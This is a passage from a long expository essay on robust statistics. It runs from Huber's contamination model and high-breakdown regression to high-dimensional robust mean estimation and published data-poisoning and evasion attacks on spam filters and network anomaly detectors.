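The least favorable distribution has much lighter tails than Huber had expected. Absurdly large values do less damage because the statistician can switch to a rule that discards them. If all the bad values lay at plus or minus 1,000, such a rule would give a variance of about 1.11, the increase that comes from losing a tenth of the sample.

In the worst case at ε = 0.1, the bad values start at 1.14 standard deviations from the center. About 18% of them lie between 1.14 and 2 standard deviations, 45% between 2 and 3, and 4% beyond 5. An observation two standard deviations out is more than twice as likely to be good as bad, so no rule can reliably separate the two.

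Noticing that something is wrong with the sample as a whole is a different matter. In a hundred observations from the least favorable distribution for 10% contamination, about four would lie beyond three standard deviations, compared with 0.3 in a normal sample, and a careful analyst would see that the tails are long. With the least favorable distribution for 1% contamination, only 0.8 would lie that far out on average, and the analyst would see nothing wrong.

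Some critics disliked the least favorable density because Huber had pieced it together from two formulas. Huber told Buja and Künsch that he found the objection unworthy and that such densities often matched real data better than the normal curve. Jeffreys's long-tailed series support the claim about real data. This is the best argument for using a worst case to guard against accidents, since here the worst case resembles what careful observers record.

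### Why Nature had to be symmetric

The figure of 1.49 holds only if the bad values are distributed symmetrically. Huber later called the assumption of exact symmetry "repugnant" and contrary to the spirit of robustness.

Huber had imposed it because only the bias from one-sided contamination matters in an unlimited sample, so the median would always be the best choice in theory. He considered the median the wrong choice for samples of ordinary size, where random error is usually the larger problem.

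How far Huber was right depends on ε and n. With 10% contamination far out on one side, the clipped score with k = 1.14 has a bias of 0.17 standard deviations and the median 0.14, but the median has more random error. The clipped score therefore has the smaller mean squared error up to about 47 observations, and the median does beyond that. The crossover is at about 140 observations for 5% contamination (k = 1.40) and about 2,000 for 1% (k = 1.95). Huber's defense therefore works for a laboratory with 30 readings but fails for a data set of 10,000 in which 5% of the values are wrong in the same direction.

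Ignoring the bias does the most damage to confidence intervals, which are supposed to contain the true value with a stated probability. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, simulated 10,000 normal samples at each of several sizes, replaced a share of the values with the number 4, and computed 95% intervals from a clipped score with k = 1.345. With 10% contamination, larger samples narrowed the intervals around the wrong value, so the share of intervals that contained the true center fell from 91% with 20 observations to 67% with 100 and 39% with 200.

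Statisticians found several ways to drop the restriction. Jaeckel (1971), in *Robust Estimates of Location*, allowed lopsided contamination but let the lopsided part shrink as the sample grows, so that bias and random error stay comparable. Under that assumption he proved a minimax result for mean squared error. Fraiman and colleagues kept ε fixed and minimized a combination of bias and variance over every H. The best score was almost exactly a clipped one, with a cutoff that falls as the sample grows. For 95% intervals and 10% contamination, the best cutoff is 0.79 with 20 observations, 0.53 with 100 and 0.34 with 500. As the cutoff falls, the estimator moves toward the median, as Huber had predicted.

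Huber had already solved the problem in another way in 1968, with a theory for samples of a fixed size. Choose a margin a. The estimate T fails if it lands more than a below the true center θ or more than a above it. Huber looked for the estimator with the smallest α such that:

P(T < θ − a) ≤ α and P(T > θ + a) ≤ α

for every θ and every distribution in the contamination neighborhood, lopsided ones included. The winner is again the M-estimator with a clipped score, and its cutoff depends on ε and a but not on the sample size.

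Clipping also appears in a related problem, deciding whether a normal distribution with variance 1 has its center at −a or +a. The usual test adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the observations, and the log-likelihood ratio of an observation x is 2ax. When some of the data may be bad, the best test limits how much any one observation can add to the sum by clipping 2ax at both ends.

Huber told Buja and Künsch that he was never sure whether the 1964 theory was the real thing. He felt more strongly that the 1968 paper was, and complained that few people knew about it. He was also puzzled that critics kept worrying about symmetry, because he saw a worse flaw in the 1964 theory. Contamination of 1% means something quite different in a sample of 10, which probably has no bad values, than in a sample of 1,000, which has about ten.

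In the 1968 theory, if the sample grows while α and the cutoff stay the same, both a and ε must shrink like 1/√n. Contamination of 10% in 100 observations then corresponds to 1% in 10,000. Huber thought this sensible because standard tests of fit can only just detect deviations of that order. In his view, diagnostics and better models should deal with larger deviations, and robustness should cover the smaller ones "in the insurance sense".

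### Too much insurance

Statisticians can also insure too heavily against outliers. Many have tried to maximize the breakdown point, particularly in regression, which Huber thought was a mistake.

Regression is more fragile than estimating a center because of leverage points, observations whose predictor values lie far from the others. Even least absolute deviations, the regression version of the median, can break down from one bad value at an extreme leverage point. Hampel suggested a remedy in 1975, Least Median of Squares (LMS), which Peter Rousseeuw later popularized. It picks the line that minimizes the median squared residual, where a residual is the vertical distance from a point to the line. LMS doesn't break down even if nearly half the points take arbitrary values.

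LMS has serious drawbacks. Its error shrinks like n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2), so cutting the error to a tenth takes a thousand times as much data instead of a hundred times. The computing effort grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. The later S-estimators recover the usual rate, but their solution may change abruptly with small changes in the data or fail to be unique. Huber cited Laurie Davies's finding that all known high-breakdown regression estimators are inherently unstable.

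Huber's clearest example is an experiment that fits a straight line to ten measurements at x = 0 and ten at x = 10. If five of the ten at one end are bad, nothing in the data shows which five are good, so no method can have a breakdown point above 5/20, or a quarter. Moving the x-values slightly, so that no two are the same, raises the breakdown point of LMS to about one half, although the experiment has hardly changed.

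The LMS fit jumps because the points clustered near x = 0 now define a slope, which LMS can extrapolate to x = 10 even when the measurements there disagree. If two points are 0.01 apart in x and rounding shifts the y-value of one by 0.01, the slope between them changes by 1 and the extrapolated prediction at x = 10 changes by 10. LMS resists a large minority of wild values but is sensitive to tiny errors in most of the data. Huber concluded that high-breakdown regression is not necessarily robust. In his essay on Tukey, he called uncritical insistence on a breakdown point near 50% just as foolish as uncritical use of a method whose breakdown point is below 5%.

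He also argued that a large, heavily contaminated sample contains enough bad values to study, and that a statistician would do better to model them than to limit their influence without examining them.

Huber's estimator has limits in regression too. For a single center, its worst-case variance is finite for every ε below 1, which Huber once considered a notable advantage over some rivals. Donoho and Montanari showed that this advantage disappears when there are many coefficients to estimate. With m observations per coefficient and normally distributed predictors, the worst-case variance of the best-tuned Huber estimator is 1/(I − 1/m), where I is the least Fisher information from the game. At 10% contamination, this variance is 1.75 with ten observations per coefficient and 5.84 with two. The variance becomes unbounded once I falls to 1/m, which happens at 19.2% contamination with two observations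 per coefficient.

They checked this by simulation with 500 observations and 250 coefficients. At 5% contamination, the standard error stayed below 1.9 even with errors of size 100. At 18.75%, it rose from 2.0 to 37.9 as the error size increased from 2 to 100. All the contamination was symmetric and affected only the measured responses, so the results don't cover leverage points.

### An opponent who stands for accidents

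Huber's mathematics includes an opponent, but every cause of outliers the founders gave to justify the model was accidental. Hampel's list of the causes of gross errors ends with the catch-all "something went wrong". The dishonest people he mentioned were analysts, who might choose whichever robust method gave the answer they wanted.

Nature's role as the opponent in Huber's theory is a mathematical technique. Huber had studied Abraham Wald's decision theory, which treats statistics as a contest against an unknown state of the world, and became convinced that a theory of robustness would have to be built on it. He later joked to Buja and Künsch that he had been like a man with a hammer, because every problem he touched had turned into a minimax problem. The technique suits accidents because nobody knows the distribution of next year's typing errors, and the loss from preparing for the worst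 distribution is only 8%.

Real accidents can be less well behaved than Anscombe assumed. Huber's favorite case came from Ansley Coale and Frederick Stephan, who noticed a surprising number of widowers aged 14 to 16 in the 1950 United States census. A few thousand punch cards had apparently gone through one column out of place, which turned a 42-year-old head of household into a 14-year-old widower. The same slip turned 32-year-olds into 13-year-old widowers, but a check for legally impossible marriages had already removed these more obvious errors. The errors came in a batch and all went in the same direction, so symmetric contamination is a poor model of them. Huber's 1968 theory handles their direction but not their dependence on each other.

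That theory also covers some deliberate contamination, although its author was insuring against accidents. Its guarantee holds for any H, so it covers values that someone planted on one side, provided that each observation still has only a probability ε of being bad, independently of the others.

The assumption that outliers are accidents affects the choice of ε and the handling of any contamination above it. The range of 1 to 10% reflects how often people and instruments fail, and a spot check of clinic records cannot show how many of them an intruder would change. Above that range, Huber relied on analysts to notice the contamination and find its cause, and he advised investigating any cluster of bad data because it often has a meaning. Coale and Stephan could do that because a card punched one column out of place leaves a pattern that nobody has tried to hide. Someone planting values can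 avoid leaving such a pattern, and Huber's least favorable density shows roughly where to put them.

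## The view that a worst-case guarantee already covers attackers

Huber's contamination model gives every observation the same independent chance of being bad. An attacker who chooses which records to change breaks that condition. Since 2016, theoretical computer scientists have developed methods whose guarantees hold without it, and many present those guarantees as protection against attackers as well as accidents.

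Suppose an estimator's error is provably at most b for every contamination of up to a fraction ε of the data. An attacker who changes no more than that fraction produces one of those contaminations, so the bound holds whatever the attacker intends. Someone who wants a particular wrong answer can't get it if it lies more than b from the truth, and a badly aimed attack does less harm than the bound allows.

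The guarantee doesn't rely on secrecy either. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) let even their weaker adversaries know the algorithm and the clean distribution before choosing the bad values, so a bound against these adversaries still holds if an attacker has read the source code.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, motivate the work with both natural outliers in biological data and poisoning attacks on machine learning. *Efficient Robust Constrained Signal Detection via Kolmogorov Width Approximations* (2026) also counts poisoning among the outliers that robust statistics handles. But some of the theory started from unintentional contamination. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, mention equipment failure, data-entry mistakes and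 overlooked subpopulations. They found such errors too erratic to model, so they assumed nothing about them. They also let their adversary look at the good data, and explain in a footnote that they use this stronger model "because we can".

### Adding, removing and replacing

The strength of a guarantee depends on which kinds of contamination it covers. The models below differ in what the adversary may do to the data and whether it sees the sample before acting.

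| Model | What the adversary may do | Sees the sample first? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huber, or additive | Mix in a share ε of values from any H | No |
| Subtractive | Remove up to a share ε of the clean distribution | No |
| Total variation | Remove up to a share ε of the clean distribution and put anything in its place | No |
| Strong | Replace up to a share ε of the actual observations with anything | Yes |

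Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Moving a fraction ε of the probability elsewhere changes no event's probability by more than ε, so the third model allows every distribution within distance ε of the clean one. It includes both additive and subtractive contamination, neither of which includes the other. Strong contamination is more powerful because the adversary can tailor the changes to the sample. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026) proves that a large enough sample makes up for this advantage.

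Learning theorists, who study how well a program can learn a rule from labeled examples, developed similar models separately. In malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, each example independently has probability η of being given to an adversary, who may replace it with anything. The good examples are therefore lost at random, much as in Huber's model. In nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole data set and chooses which examples to corrupt. Blanc and Valiant treat nasty noise and strong contamination as the same adversary.

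*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) compares Huber contamination, which adds values, with total variation contamination, which replaces them, for the task of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. Up to a constant factor, the task needs no more observations under total variation contamination at level ε than under Huber contamination at level 2ε. The factor of 2 can't be reduced in general. For this task, a statistician with a guarantee only for added values can therefore cover replaced values by preparing for twice the contamination.

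### What replacement does to the median

The median's maximum bias at 10% Huber contamination was 0.14 standard deviations. Suppose instead that an adversary removes the lowest tenth of a very large standard normal sample and puts enormous values in its place. The share of the new data below a point m near the center is Φ(m) − 0.1. The median is where that share equals one half, so Φ(m) = 0.6 and m = 0.25. For any ε below one half:

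maximum bias under replacement = Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε)

| ε | Median's maximum bias, values added | Median's maximum bias, values replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.066 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| 0.49 | 2.06 | 2.33 |

For small ε, replacement almost doubles the bias, because each change removes a low value and adds a high one. If heights have a standard deviation of 7 centimeters, replacing 10% of them can move the median by 1.8 centimeters instead of 1. The breakdown point is one half in both columns.

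No estimator has a smaller worst-case error under replacement than the median. For example, two normal curves with centers 0.51 standard deviations apart are at total variation distance 0.2. An equal blend of the two is at distance 0.1 from each, so an adversary who replaces 10% of the data can turn either one into the blend. Any estimate based only on the blend must miss one of the centers by at least 0.25 standard deviations. The best possible error grows slowly as the replaced fraction ε approaches one half. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) shows that the square of this error grows like log(1/(1 − 2ε)), and at ε = 0.499 the median's maximum bias is only 3.1 standard deviations.

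An adversary who replaces values can make two clean distributions indistinguishable if the distance between them is at most 2ε. One who only adds values can do so if the distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). The same expressions appear in learning theory. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* gives 2η and η/(1 − η) as the lowest error rates that a fixed decision rule can reach under nasty and malicious noise, respectively. At η = 0.1, these are 20% and about 11%.

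### Ten thousand variables

For a single list of numbers, a guarantee against every contamination is easy to get, because the median is quick to compute and no other estimator has a better worst case. Such a guarantee is harder to get for data with many variables.

A record with d variables is a point in d-dimensional space. Suppose that d is 10,000 and that the clean variables are independent and normal with standard deviation 1 around an unknown center. If the error of an estimate is its straight-line distance from that center, the mean of a million clean records has an error of about 0.1.

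Clean records lie far from the center. A clean record's squared distance is the sum of 10,000 squared deviations that average 1, so its distance is about √10,000 = 100, and more than 99% of clean records lie between 98 and 102. Suppose a tenth of the records are bad, and each bad record is exactly 1 above the center in every variable. No single value looks odd, since nearly a third of clean values are farther out than 1. Each bad record is exactly 100 from the center, so checking distances doesn't reveal it either. But the bad records all lie in the same direction, so together they move the mean by 0.1 × 100 = 10.

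Someone might notice that a tenth of the records are identical, so the adversary can scatter the bad values around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The typical distance of the bad records is still 100, and the mean still moves by 8.

Taking the median of each variable separately does worse than the mean here. The bad values of 1 lie above the shifted median of 0.14, so they shift it as far as larger values would. An error of 0.14 in each of 10,000 variables puts the estimate 14 from the center, and the distance can reach 25 if the adversary may replace good values. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the records, doesn't solve the problem either. Every record pulls on it equally, and the bad tenth all pull in the same direction, which moves it about 11 from the center.

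Diakonikolas and Kane report that most natural ways of extending the median to d variables have errors that grow like ε√d. The unavoidable error doesn't grow with d, because the two normal distributions that set the limit of 0.14 for added values need to differ in only one direction.

### The deepest point

In 1975 Tukey proposed an estimator whose error stays small in any number of dimensions. It relies on the depth of a point, which is the smallest share of records on either side of any flat boundary through that point, counting records on the boundary. The Tukey median is the deepest point, and for a single list of numbers it is the ordinary median.

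In the example, the shifted mean has a depth of only about 0.1, because a cut through it at right angles to the direction of the bad records leaves essentially no clean records on the far side. Every cut through the true center leaves half of the clean records on each side, so its depth is about one half.

*Short course on robust statistics* turns this comparison into a proof. With a very large sample, an adversary who replaces a share ε of the records can lower the depth of the true center to 1/2 − ε at worst. For a point at distance r from the center, the cut facing directly away from the center leaves a share Φ(−r) of the clean records beyond it, plus at most ε bad ones. If the point is at least as deep as the center, then:

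Φ(−r) + ε ≥ 1/2 − ε, so r ≤ Φ⁻¹(1/2 + 2ε)

At ε = 0.1, the Tukey median is therefore at most 0.52 from the center, whether there are ten variables or 10,000. The theorem requires ε below 1/8 and a sample that is large compared with the number of variables, d.

The deepest point is hard to find. According to the course notes, computing it takes on the order of n^(d−1) steps, a number with about 50,000 digits for n = 100,000 records and d = 10,000 variables. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an alternative that takes the median in each of a large set of directions and combines the answers, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d.

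Checking a manageable number of random directions doesn't work. In a random direction, the bad records in the example lie about one standard deviation from the center, as clean records do. The chance that they lie ten standard deviations out in a random direction is less than one in 10²².

### The spectral filter

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane and three colleagues, 2016) gave the first polynomial-time method whose error doesn't grow with the number of variables, d. Polynomial time means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. In the same year Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala independently published a method whose error grows only like the square root of log d.

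The method isn't designed to find every bad record. If the bad records lay at distance 100 in random directions, nobody could tell them from good ones, but they would mostly cancel out. A hundred thousand of them in a million records would move the mean by about 0.03. Bad records can move the mean further only if they tend to point in the same direction.

Bad records that shift the mean in one direction also increase the variance in that direction. If a share ε of bad records moves the mean by s, they must lie an average of s/ε from the true center in that direction, which adds at least ε(s/ε)² = s²/ε to the average squared distance from the center. In the example, s is 10 and ε is 0.1, so this adds 1,000. The variance around the shifted mean is about 900, compared with 1 for clean data.

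A computer can find the direction of greatest variance without trying them one by one. It is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of variables varies together, and the variance in that direction is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Standard software computes both, and the word "spectral" refers to the eigenvalues. In the version in the course notes, the filter runs as follows:

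1. Give every record the same weight.
2. Compute the weighted mean and the weighted covariance matrix.
3. Find the direction of greatest variance and the variance in it.
4. If that variance is close to what clean data would have, stop and report the weighted mean.
5. Otherwise, score each record by its squared distance from the weighted mean along that direction. Cut each weight in proportion to the score, so that the record with the highest score drops to zero, and return to step 2.

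In the example, the weighted mean starts 10 away from the center. Each bad record lies 90 beyond that mean and scores 8,100, while a clean record scores about 100. One round removes all the weight from the identical bad records and about 1% of the weight from the clean ones. Apart from ordinary sampling error, the mean's error falls from 10 to less than 0.01.

The filter needs more rounds to remove less obvious bad records, and it removes some good records too. Diakonikolas and Kane stress that it's impossible to remove only bad records. An earlier method for malicious noise removed a record only when it was certainly bad, and its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension. The filter removes more bad weight than good. When the variance is far above normal, most of the excess comes from bad records, so they hold most of the total score. Since at most a share ε of the records is bad, the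 filter would remove all the bad weight before it removed much good weight.

The stopping rule works because the remaining bad records can't shift the mean far if no direction has unusually large variance. Suppose the good records have variance 1 in every direction, the bad ones make up a tenth of the data, and the largest variance found is 1.1. If the mean of the bad records is a distance g from the mean of the good ones, that separation contributes 0.1 × 0.9 × g² to the variance in that direction, and the good records contribute 0.9. So g is at most 1.5, and the overall mean is off by at most a tenth of that, 0.15. Diakonikolas and Kane prove a general version that also allows for good records that the adversary has removed.

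When the clean data are normal with a known covariance matrix, the filter's error is at most a constant times ε√log(1/ε), even under strong contamination, if the sample size is on the order of d/ε². With d = 10,000 variables and ε = 0.1, that is about a million records times a constant. The proofs hold for ε below some small constant and don't optimize the multiplier, so they are a better guide to how the error grows with ε than to its size in a given data set.

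### The price of fast computation

The Tukey median's error is of order ε, and the filter's is of order ε√log(1/ε). The extra factor arises because an adversary who can remove good records can hide the increased variance that the filter uses to detect outliers.

If an adversary removes the lowest tenth of the records along one direction, the mean of the rest rises by 0.195 and their variance drops to 0.71. Replacing the missing tenth with records 2.2 standard deviations above the center brings the variance back to 1 and leaves the mean off by 0.39. An adversary who can only add records can't offset the variance they add by removing others, so if the variance has to stay at 1, added records can move the mean by only 0.105.

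| ε | Shift of the mean with variance still 1, records added | Shift of the mean with variance still 1, records replaced | Smallest worst-case error of any estimator under replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.054 | 0.025 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0067 | 0.0025 |

Under replacement, the hidden shift is 1.6 times the smallest achievable error at ε = 0.1 and 2.7 times at ε = 0.001. The ratio grows slowly as ε shrinks, at the rate √log(1/ε).

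An adversary can match the third and fourth moments of a normal distribution as well as its variance. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, built contaminated distributions that are exactly normal in every direction except one, where they match the first several moments of a normal distribution. To find that direction, an algorithm has to estimate essentially all the moments of the next order, and 10,000 variables already have a trillion third-order moments.

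Their theorem concerns statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages of functions. When the adversary may both add and remove points, no such algorithm can achieve an error of lower order than ε√log(1/ε) in polynomial time. They also gave an algorithm that reaches order ε, but the power of the dimension d in its running time grows as ε shrinks. The theorem doesn't rule out a fast algorithm of another kind, although nearly all known techniques for such problems are statistical query algorithms.

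When an attacker can only add records, a fast algorithm can reach error of order ε. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* does this by examining many directions at once. A good record may be far out in one direction, but it is unlikely to be far out in many perpendicular directions, so the algorithm treats records that are far out in many as suspect. A slower exhaustive method handles the few directions that remain. For small ε the error is about 1.8ε, and no method can get below about 1.25ε. The adversary in that paper sees the good records but can't remove any, so the gap between the two models comes from the power to remove records. In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023), Diakonikolas and colleagues reached order ε from about d/ε² records, in time almost proportional to the size of the data.

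The gap can be far wider in learning problems where the learner knows how the inputs are distributed. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* proves this under the assumption that one-way functions exist, which is standard in cryptography. For any factor, say 1,000, there is then a learning problem that a fast algorithm can solve under malicious noise at some rate, but on which no fast algorithm does noticeably better than guessing under nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate. The problems in the proof are artificial. The paper also proves that the two kinds of noise are essentially equivalent for fast algorithms when the learner must succeed for every distribution of inputs.

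*The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) reports that a trimmed mean for many variables has the best possible error but no known polynomial-time implementation. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) compares two methods for regression with d variables under strong contamination. An exponential-time method reaches an error of order ε with about d/ε² observations, while an earlier polynomial-time method reaches ε log(1/ε) but needs about d²/ε². For 10,000 variables and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the exponential-time method needs a million observations and the polynomial-time method needs ten billion. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) gives evidence that the gap between what is statistically possible and what fast algorithms can achieve is super-polynomial when an adversary corrupts only the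 measured responses after seeing the data.

For mean estimation, the accuracy lost by using a fast algorithm is small compared with the accuracy gained over simple methods. At ε = 0.1 and d = 10,000, the simple methods can be off by 10 or more, while the hidden shift in the table is 0.39. A supporter of this view can reasonably say that theorists have largely solved the problem of estimating a mean under attack, provided the assumptions hold.

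### What the guarantee requires

The theorems need an upper limit on ε. Canonne and colleagues give the algorithm ε in advance and note that this is no disadvantage in their testing problem, because the algorithm can compute the largest ε its sample lets it tolerate. The statistician must still judge whether the real contamination is below that value, and against an attacker that judgment must be based on who can write to the data.

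A small error in ε can have large effects. Vallinayagam and colleagues constructed a pair of distributions, each with only three possible values, for which the best test at one contamination level becomes no better than a coin toss at a slightly higher level. The sum of its two error probabilities approaches 1 as the sample grows. Overestimating ε by a similarly small amount can greatly increase the number of observations needed. They chose the distributions to produce this behavior, and most pairs may be less sensitive to ε. The 10% trimmed mean also fails abruptly at 10% contamination.

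Researchers have also studied how much precision a confidence interval must lose when ε is unknown. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) reports that Luo and Gao found the smallest possible loss for a single variable earlier that year, and extends the question to many variables.

The theorems also assume that the clean data have a known shape. Suppose that 99% of an insurer's policies have no claims in a year and 1% have claims of $100,000, so the mean is $1,000. An adversary who changes that 1% to zero leaves a file of zeros, which no method can distinguish from that of an insurer with no claims. Estimating the mean as zero then gives an error of $1,000. The clean data have a standard deviation of about $10,000, so the error is a tenth of a standard deviation, or √ε standard deviations with ε = 0.01.

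Diakonikolas and Kane list the best possible error under several assumptions. The last column below gives each rate at ε = 0.01, without constants.

| Assumption about the clean data | Error grows like | At ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, known covariance | ε | 0.010 |
| Tails no heavier than normal, known covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 |
| Bounded fourth moments, known covariance | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 |
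| Bounded variance in every direction | √ε | 0.10 |

Polynomial-time algorithms achieve all these rates under strong contamination, except the rate for normal data. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) also describes the optimal rates as known and efficiently achievable for several classes of clean data.

Known covariance is a strong assumption. The filter flags a variance of 900 as a sign of bad records because the clean variance is assumed to be 1. If honest records varied that much in some direction, for example because customers' spending differed widely, the filter would remove the big spenders. Rescaling the data solves this only if the clean covariance is known or can be estimated robustly. When both the mean and the covariance are unknown, the 2017 algorithm for added records still reaches an error of order ε, but its running time grows faster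 than any fixed power of 1/ε.

Finally, the theorems measure error as the distance between an estimate and one true parameter, such as the mean. This distance combines the errors in all the variables, so a limit on it doesn't prevent an attacker from putting the whole permitted error into the one variable that matters to them. In the example, a limit of 0.52 on the Tukey median's total error still allows one variable to be wrong by half a standard deviation while the other 9,999 are exact.

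The guarantee can extend from means to trained models. Many training methods repeatedly average the gradients of the examples, which indicate how the model should change to fit each one better. Diakonikolas and Kane explain how a robust estimate can replace that average. The resulting guarantee concerns the model's average loss on clean data, which can stay low while the model is badly wrong about a few cases an attacker chose.

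## The view that an attacker is not an outlier

The guarantees in the previous section cover every way of corrupting up to a share ε of the data. Researchers who study attacks on working systems mostly accept those theorems but object that real attackers often do something else. An attacker may corrupt as much data as is worth corrupting, alter every record a little, or leave the training data unchanged and disguise the inputs to the trained model.

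### Spam filters and network monitors

Early examples came from spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that nearly all data-mining methods assume that the process producing the data doesn't depend on what the data miner does. Spammers violate this assumption. When filters that count words began to work, spammers added innocent words to their messages and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation. When the filters adapted, spammers found new tricks. Methods that allow for changes in the data over time don't solve the problem, because they don't account for changes made in response to the filter.

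Dalvi and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game in which each change to a message costs the spammer something and each delivered message earns something. The filter scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks a message if its total score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a message is 2.0 over the threshold. Replacing a telltale word lowers the total by 1.5 but costs the spammer 3, because the message then sells less well. Adding an innocent word lowers it by 0.7 and costs 1. The cheapest disguise is to add three innocent words, which the spammer will do if a delivered message is worth more than 3. The defender can work out the same disguise and adjust the filter to account for it.

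*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classifies attacks by whether the attacker alters the training data or only the inputs to a trained system, whether the attacker wants harmful items to get through or legitimate ones to be blocked, and whether the attacker cares about one particular item or about errors in general. The survey lists robust statistics among several defenses against attackers who alter the training data, and recommends methods with a high breakdown point and a bounded influence function.

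An attack on SpamBayes, a widely known spam filter, shows that poisoned data need not contain gross errors. The attacker sends emails containing tens of thousands of common words. The user correctly marks them as spam, and the retrained filter treats ordinary words as evidence of spam, so it starts to block legitimate mail. Even the weakest version, which used the words in an ordinary dictionary, caused errors on 10% of legitimate messages, enough to make the filter unusable. Every record in the training data was still accurate, because the attacker's emails had arrived and were spam.

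*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) uses robust statistics to protect a detector that monitors traffic on a large network. Normal traffic on the different links rises and falls together, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. The detector finds those patterns in a week of data, subtracts them from new measurements, and raises an alarm if what remains is large. Before flooding a victim with traffic along one route, an attacker can send varying amounts of junk traffic, called chaff, along that route. This increases the variance there and shifts one of the main patterns toward the route, so the detector treats the later flood as normal variation. The detector treats a direction of unusually high variance as normal, whereas the spectral filter in the previous section treats it as suspicious.

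With moderate amounts of chaff, the original detector did little better than guessing. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the variance with a measure based on the median absolute deviation and chose an alarm threshold suited to longer tails. On data from a real research network, with simulated attacks, the new detector did far better than the original when the data was poisoned and lost little accuracy on unpoisoned data.

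This is good evidence that robust statistics can help against attackers, but the attackers in the test designed their chaff to increase variance, the weak point of the original detector. The results don't show how well the new detector would work against chaff designed to defeat it. That matters because, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers studying attacks on trained models have repeatedly published defenses they had tested only against weak attackers, and stronger attacks later broke them.

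### How an attacker differs from Nature

In Huber's game, Nature's only aim is to increase the statistician's loss. A network attacker wants a flood of traffic to reach its victim and doesn't care about the variance for its own sake. Having such a goal can restrain an attacker, since a spammer won't disguise a message so thoroughly that it no longer sells anything. It can also lead the attacker to concentrate the damage on the few cases that matter.

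The rules of the game also fix ε for Nature, whereas an attacker chooses how much data to corrupt. Suppose a seller can add fake records to a database of 1,000 genuine ones at $5 each. Adding 111 costs $555, makes 10% of the records fake and moves the median by at most 0.14 standard deviations. Adding 333 costs $1,665, makes 25% of them fake and moves the median by at most 0.43. The contamination fraction therefore depends on the price of a record and on how much the shift is worth to the seller.

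Attackers can also spread an attack over time. The network detector relearns its patterns every week, so Rubinstein and colleagues simulated an attacker who starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. They called this the Boiling Frog attack. It used far less chaff than the one-week attacks and let through as many floods, but it took longer.

Finally, the attacker moves after the defender has committed to a method, as in the games that Barreno and colleagues describe. Suppose that an analyst discards every value more than three standard deviations from the median and averages the rest. If a tenth of the data are typing errors of size 100, the rule removes them all and the average is almost right. An attacker who knows the rule puts the same number of bad values at 3, where the analyst keeps them, and moves the average by about 0.3. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum,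 Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar attack on outlier detectors that places the poisoned points close together so that they don't look isolated.

The worst-case bounds in the previous section cover the last move, since they hold even if the attacker has read the analyst's code. How much data the attacker chooses to corrupt is a harder problem, because those bounds take ε as given.

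### Small changes to every record

Someone who can write to a database need not stop at a tenth of the records. Lai and Bayraktar (2018), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, let the attacker see the whole sample and change every value in it. No estimator could survive that without some other restriction, so they limit the overall size of the changes. If the attacker changes the N values by Δx₁, …, Δx_N, the limit is:

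(|Δx₁|ᵖ + … + |Δx_N|ᵖ) / N ≤ ηᵖ

With p = 2, η is the largest root-mean-square change the attacker may make. The adversarial influence function is the limit, as η goes to zero, of the largest change the attacker can cause in the estimate divided by η. The ordinary influence function instead measures the effect of a tiny share of bad values that may lie anywhere.

For an M-estimator of the center with score ψ and p = 2, the value in a large sample is:

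√E[ψ′²] / E[ψ′]

The adversarial influence is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if the slope ψ′ is constant, which makes the estimator the mean. An attacker with a limited budget uses it on the values that move the estimate most. Every value counts equally in the mean, so the attacker gains nothing by singling any out. Small changes to values beyond the cutoff don't affect Huber's clipped score, so the attacker uses the whole budget on the share β within the cutoff, and the adversarial influence is √(1/β). For the 10% trimmed mean, it is √(1/0.8), or about 1.12. The median of an odd number of values depends only on the middle one, so the whole budget goes there and the adversarial influence is √N, or about 100 for 10,001 values.

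The last figure applies only until the middle value reaches its neighbor. Lai and Bayraktar note that their measure describes vanishingly small changes and leave larger ones to later work, but for the mean and the median these are easy to calculate.

Suppose an attacker may change the sleep data by a root-mean-square amount of 0.1 hours, or six minutes. The attacker can raise the mean the most by adding six minutes to every patient's figure, which moves the mean from 1.58 to 1.68 hours. To raise the median, the attacker changes only the two values of 1.3 and the one value of 1.4, setting all three to 1.51. This moves the median from 1.30 to 1.51 hours, about twice as far as the mean.

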